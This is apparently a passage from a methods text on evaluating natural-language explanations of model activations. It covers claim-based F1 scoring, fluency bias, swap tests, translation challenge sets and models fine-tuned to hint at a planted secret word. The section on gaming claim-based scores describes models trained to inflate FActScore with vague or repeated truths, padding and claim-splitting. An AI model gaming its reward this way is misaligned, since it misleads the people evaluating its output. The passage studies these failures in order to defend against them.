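Take the tenant's letter to Mr Hale again, which asks for a £900 deposit and threatens court. Suppose researchers have also fine-tuned the target model to hint at the word "lighthouse" without stating it. Probes confirm that the activation at the end of the letter contains four facts: the writer is a tenant, wants a deposit back and threatens to go to court, and the secret word is "lighthouse". Two verbalizers explain this activation:

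- Explanation A: "A tenant is writing to get back a £1,200 deposit. She is a nurse in Leeds, the flat was damp, and the landlord has apologised and promised to pay by Friday."
- Explanation B: "Letter of tenant, deposit wanting back, under it word lighthouse."

The judge counts a claim as supported if either the letter or the record of what the researchers planted backs it. The content score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

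| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8 | 3 |
| Supported claims | 2 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Known facts recovered | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Content F1 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Fluency | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Average of content and fluency | 0.67 | 0.63 |

B is far better on content, and six of A's eight claims have no support, but averaging in fluency still puts A first. A wins whenever fluency makes up more than 47% of the total score. Even at 10%, a perfectly fluent explanation can beat a very clumsy one whose content score is almost 0.09 higher. Competing explanations of the same activation may often be closer than that, so fluency should only be used to break ties.

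B's F1 is no higher than that of a text-only baseline. A model that has read the letter but not the activation might write, "A tenant wants a £900 deposit back and threatens to go to court." All of its claims are supported and it recovers three of the four facts, so its F1 is 0.86, the same as B's. Subtracting the baseline gives B a score of zero and A a score of −0.52. The comparison also has to be made fact by fact, because B's zero doesn't show that B found the secret word, which a reader of the letter couldn't know, and missed the threat stated in the letter.

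A hard swap test scores A and B against another tenant's letter about a deposit, processed by a copy of the model that hints at "violin". The known facts are now the tenant, the deposit, a broken boiler and "violin". A still scores 0.33, so its whole score came from the topic. B falls from 0.86 to 0.57 because "lighthouse" is now wrong.

The number of probed claims limits how far anyone should trust the judge. If a researcher checks 50 random claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Probe results are often inconclusive, so the researcher should also report how many claims remained undecided.

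### Taking style away from the judge

Automatic judges can learn to reward style and length because these often go along with quality. Durmus and colleagues found this in scores for both summaries and chatbot replies. On one collection of conversations, they combined a reply's length with its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. This measure doesn't depend on what the other speaker said, yet it matched human ratings better than any of the three trained metrics they tested. A new judge of explanations should have to match human ratings better than a baseline like this.

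They also trained a metric to ignore such a shortcut. One part of the network learned to detect unfaithful summaries and another learned to predict how much of the summary was copied, while training changed the shared representation to make the second prediction fail. Among systems that rarely copied and were mostly faithful, the new metric picked the more faithful of two systems 59% of the time, up from 38%. Across all the systems, it did so 85% of the time, up from 80%. The same method could keep a judge of explanations from relying on fluency, but 59% is not far above chance.

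Rewriting explanations as claims is simpler and needs no training. The main risk is that the rewriting model will correct a mistake or add a detail, so a second model should confirm that the original explanation states every claim on the list. The list can also vary between runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran a claim-based scorer twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Splitting every verbalizer's explanations into claims with the same method and averaging over several runs should reduce the problem.

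### ACES, a test for translation metrics

A scorer also needs testing. Translation researchers test theirs with challenge sets, which are collections of translation pairs where one translation is known to be better. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 examples covering 68 types of problem and 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. In one, the German source says that a freedom *könnte* end, which the good translation renders as "could" and the incorrect one as "will". In another, the incorrect translation swaps the years in which a man spoke in Oslo and Zurich.

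A metric passes an example if it gives the good translation the higher score. Ties count as failures. The published measure is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by the total, which converts to these average pass rates for 24 metrics:

| Error in the incorrect translation | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Omits content | 86% |
| Mistranslates content | 68% |
| Adds content | 65% |
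| Uses too general a word, such as "vehicle" for "car" | 58% |
| Is in a similar but wrong language | 54% |

No metric was best at everything. The one with the highest weighted total, KG-BERTScore, passed only 27% of the examples in which the incorrect translation contained untranslated text.

Many translation metrics that received the source text made little use of it. In some examples, the German source refers to a female baker, the English reference says only "the baker", and the two candidates say "female baker" and "male baker". Only the source shows which candidate is right. Across several tests of this type, COMET-22, the best metric that used both source and reference, passed 67%. COMETKiwi, which has no reference and so must rely on the source, passed 84%. COMET-22 also had a strong bias towards women. When the source referred to a man in a stereotypically female job, it passed only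 19%.

Similarity to the reference also caused scoring errors in metrics. When an incorrect translation reused most of the reference's words but changed the meaning, as in the Oslo example, neural metrics that used a reference passed about 53% of cases on average, compared with 62% for those that didn't.

Some of the incorrect translations could be identified from the translation alone. HWTSC-TLM, a metric that receives only the translation, passed 71% of the mistranslation examples, which was above average. It did best on errors such as missing or wrong pronouns, which can make a sentence ungrammatical. Part of the challenge set therefore tested fluency, although it was meant to test accuracy.

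Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, extended the tests to 47 metrics and also tested language models as judges. The language models did worse than metrics that count matching words or characters, though newer models are much stronger. The researchers also marked where each error was, and the best metric at locating them reached an F1 of only 26.9 out of 100. That score is probably too low. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the annotations cover only the error the researchers introduced, so a metric loses points for correctly marking another error in the same sentence.

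ACES complements the swap test because, as Gain and colleagues point out, it changes the translation instead of the source.

### Building pairs for explanations

Similar pairs can test a scorer of explanations. For the tenant's letter, a good explanation might be "A tenant wants a £900 deposit back from a landlord and threatens to go to court." The first four pairs below set a worse explanation against it, and the last replaces it with a clumsy version:

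| Test | Better explanation | Worse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | The good explanation | "A tenant wants a £900 deposit back from a bank and threatens to go to court." |
| Reversed relation | The good explanation | "A landlord wants a £900 deposit back from a tenant and threatens to go to court." |
| Dropped claim | The good explanation | "A tenant wants a £900 deposit back from a landlord." |
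| Smooth nonsense | The good explanation | "The writer moves from a settled past towards a decisive moment of resolution." |
| Clumsy truth | "Tenant from landlord £900 deposit back wants, court threatening." | "A tenant thanks a landlord for promptly returning a £900 deposit." |

Researchers should report the pass rate for each test separately, since a scorer that catches smooth nonsense may still miss reversed relations. *Beyond Prompts* similarly separately measures how often a translation evaluator picks the more accurate translation and how often it picks the more fluent one. Each test also needs many pairs. With 100 pairs, an observed pass rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%, while 400 pairs narrow the range to about 55% to 65%.

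Before using the pairs, the researcher should test them on a scorer that sees only the explanations. This scorer should do no better than chance on pairs with swapped entities or reversed relations. If it does better, the worse explanations probably read less naturally, and the researcher should rewrite the set. The scorer should also fail most of the pairs in which the true explanation is clumsily worded, since those reward a scorer for ignoring polish.

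The changed detail must also be in the activation. If the activation doesn't contain the amount, a scorer that rates £900 and £600 equally hasn't made an error, but it would be counted as failing the test.

### Planted facts

Researchers can be more confident about what an activation contains if they put the information there themselves, as in the earlier experiments with secret words and generated stories.

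Planting different facts in two copies of a model allows a strict test. Suppose copy 1 hints at "lighthouse" and copy 2 at "violin", and both process the same letter. Let s(w, k) be the score of an explanation that names the word w when the scorer checks it against the activation from copy k. Then calculate

D = [s(lighthouse, 1) − s(violin, 1)] − [s(lighthouse, 2) − s(violin, 2)].

A scorer that responds to the planted word will have a positive D. If it scores "lighthouse" 0.2 higher whatever the activation, that 0.2 cancels out and D is zero. A judge who relies on the text also gets zero, because the letter is the same in both cases. The scorer must not receive the record of planted facts, since it won't have one when it scores ordinary explanations.

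The researcher still needs a probe to confirm that the activation contains the planted fact, and a verbalizer that never learned that fact. Even then, a scorer that detects the strong traces of a planted word may miss a faint, naturally occurring plan, so a good result on planted facts is necessary but not sufficient.

### Gaming a score based on claims

A score that counts claims rewards making a larger number of true ones, even if they convey little. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with FActScore, which splits a generated biography into claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. They fine-tuned two models to write biographies full of vague truths or repetitions, for example by calling a footballer a player, then a member of a squad, then a player in a league.

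| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, vague truths | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated truths | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, vague truths | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored higher by saying almost nothing than a much better model did with ordinary biographies. The researchers' fix, CORE, gives each claim the weight −log P, where P is the claim's probability given obvious statements such as "this is a person". It then keeps the set with the highest total weight among those in which no claim follows from another. This prevented the inflated scores but also lowered some legitimate ones. On medical questions, a related score for ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. CORE also relies on other models to determine which claims follow from others, and those models can be wrong.

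Vague claims about activations need a similar countermeasure. A researcher could estimate the share of texts a claim is true of and weight the claim by −log₂ of that share. If 90% of texts are in English, "the text is in English" is worth 0.15 bits, while a claim true of one text in 10,000 is worth 13.3 bits. But one mistake by the judge about a rare claim can then change the whole score. A wrong specific claim also lowers a verbalizer's score more than a wrong vague one, which may lead it to make vague claims again.

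Padding works in much the same way. If explanation A added ten safe truths about the letter, such as that it contains several sentences, 12 of its 18 claims would be supported and its content F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.57. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports this effect in training. Rewarding a model for the accuracy and number of its claims produced general statements that had little to do with the question, and a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's 36.9% of the time. When the researchers combined the accuracy reward with one for relevance, the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, and most of the gain in accuracy remained.

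Amatya and colleagues retrained a model by this method, using a tenth of the original training steps, and found that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. They also tried filtering out irrelevant claims when scoring, which lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that gave long answers. According to human labels, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so it discarded a lot of relevant material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a stricter rule in training, rewarding each part of an answer only if it is both correct and necessary. That suits tasks with a list of required points, but nobody has a complete list for an activation.

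A verbalizer can also raise its precision by splitting one true claim into many tiny ones. "A tenant wants a deposit back" could become claims such as "there is a person", "the person rents a home" and "there is a deposit". If A's two supported claims became ten, its precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.63 without any new information. To counter this, the evaluator can have its own program do the splitting and merge any claims that follow from one another. This takes more computation and risks merging claims that differ in some small but important way.

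An explanation can also improve its chance of getting a claim right by listing alternatives, such as dating a letter to Tuesday in one snippet and Friday in another. The judge can count contradictory claims as wrong unless the explanation settles on one of them, but this discards a true claim whenever one of the alternatives was correct.

The easiest way to avoid errors is to say very little. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the method with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per response, while the untrained model averaged 12. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem during training. Rewarding the model for making about as many claims as before restored longer answers but risked more errors. Scoring recall works better because it rewards particular facts rather than the number of claims,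 but the facts must be known in advance.

A list of true claims can mislead. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%. In an explanation, "someone owes £900" and "someone threatens to go to court" could both be true while the reader attributes them to the wrong people. The splitter should therefore name the people in each claim. The judge should also check how the claims fit together, although this takes more time and gives the judge more chances to err.

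Researchers can test for some of these weaknesses before anyone exploits them. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) collects phrases that are common in high-scoring summaries, removes any with factual content, and appends the rest to other summaries to see whether the scores rise. The same test would work on explanations. WMT has made attacks on metrics a regular part of its 2026 evaluation. Participants called Breakers write challenge sets, which metric developers, called Builders, must score. New attacks each year are useful because developers can learn to pass a fixed set. Pombal and colleagues showed that, in translation, using one metric in training can also inflate scores on related metrics, so the final scorer should have as little in common with the reward as possible.

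### When a rough explanation is good enough

Someone could object that the procedure undervalues readable text. People who have to read hundreds of explanations may skip the clumsy ones, and an accurate explanation is no use if nobody finishes it. Bell Laboratories' engineers needed more time for the machine translations. An unclear sentence can also mislead. B's "under it word lighthouse" could mean that the word appears under the letter, as a signature would.

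That last example is a problem for the first step of the procedure because a strong language model may turn B into three clear claims that a human reader would not get from it. The content score would then overstate what people learn from B. Researchers can check this by asking a few people to list the claims in the original explanation and comparing their lists with the judge's. If people consistently misunderstand a sentence, it has failed to convey its content, and the score should reflect that.

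Clumsiness is much easier to repair than missing content. An editor who has only B's three claims can write, "A tenant wants a deposit back, and the model has the word 'lighthouse' in mind," but no editor could find "lighthouse" in A, which leaves it out. The editor might introduce errors, but the researcher can check for them by comparing the new version with the list of claims.

A stronger objection is that many researchers use explanations to get ideas to test, not as conclusions. The released NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested were useful even though most of their claims lacked support. A researcher who tests A's claims in random order will need three tests on average to find a true one. This takes minutes if each test means asking the model a question, so low precision hardly matters, but it could take days if each test means retraining a model.

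Precision may be the wrong measure for generating hypotheses. A's true claims give the researcher no leads, because both are in the letter. An explanation with 19 false claims and one true one, "lighthouse", has a precision of 5% but could be more useful than an accurate summary of the text. A better score would be the number of true claims that the text-only baseline misses, per hour of reading and testing. A team looking for leads could accept a high rate of false claims and run the full procedure only on the claims it intends to publish or act on.
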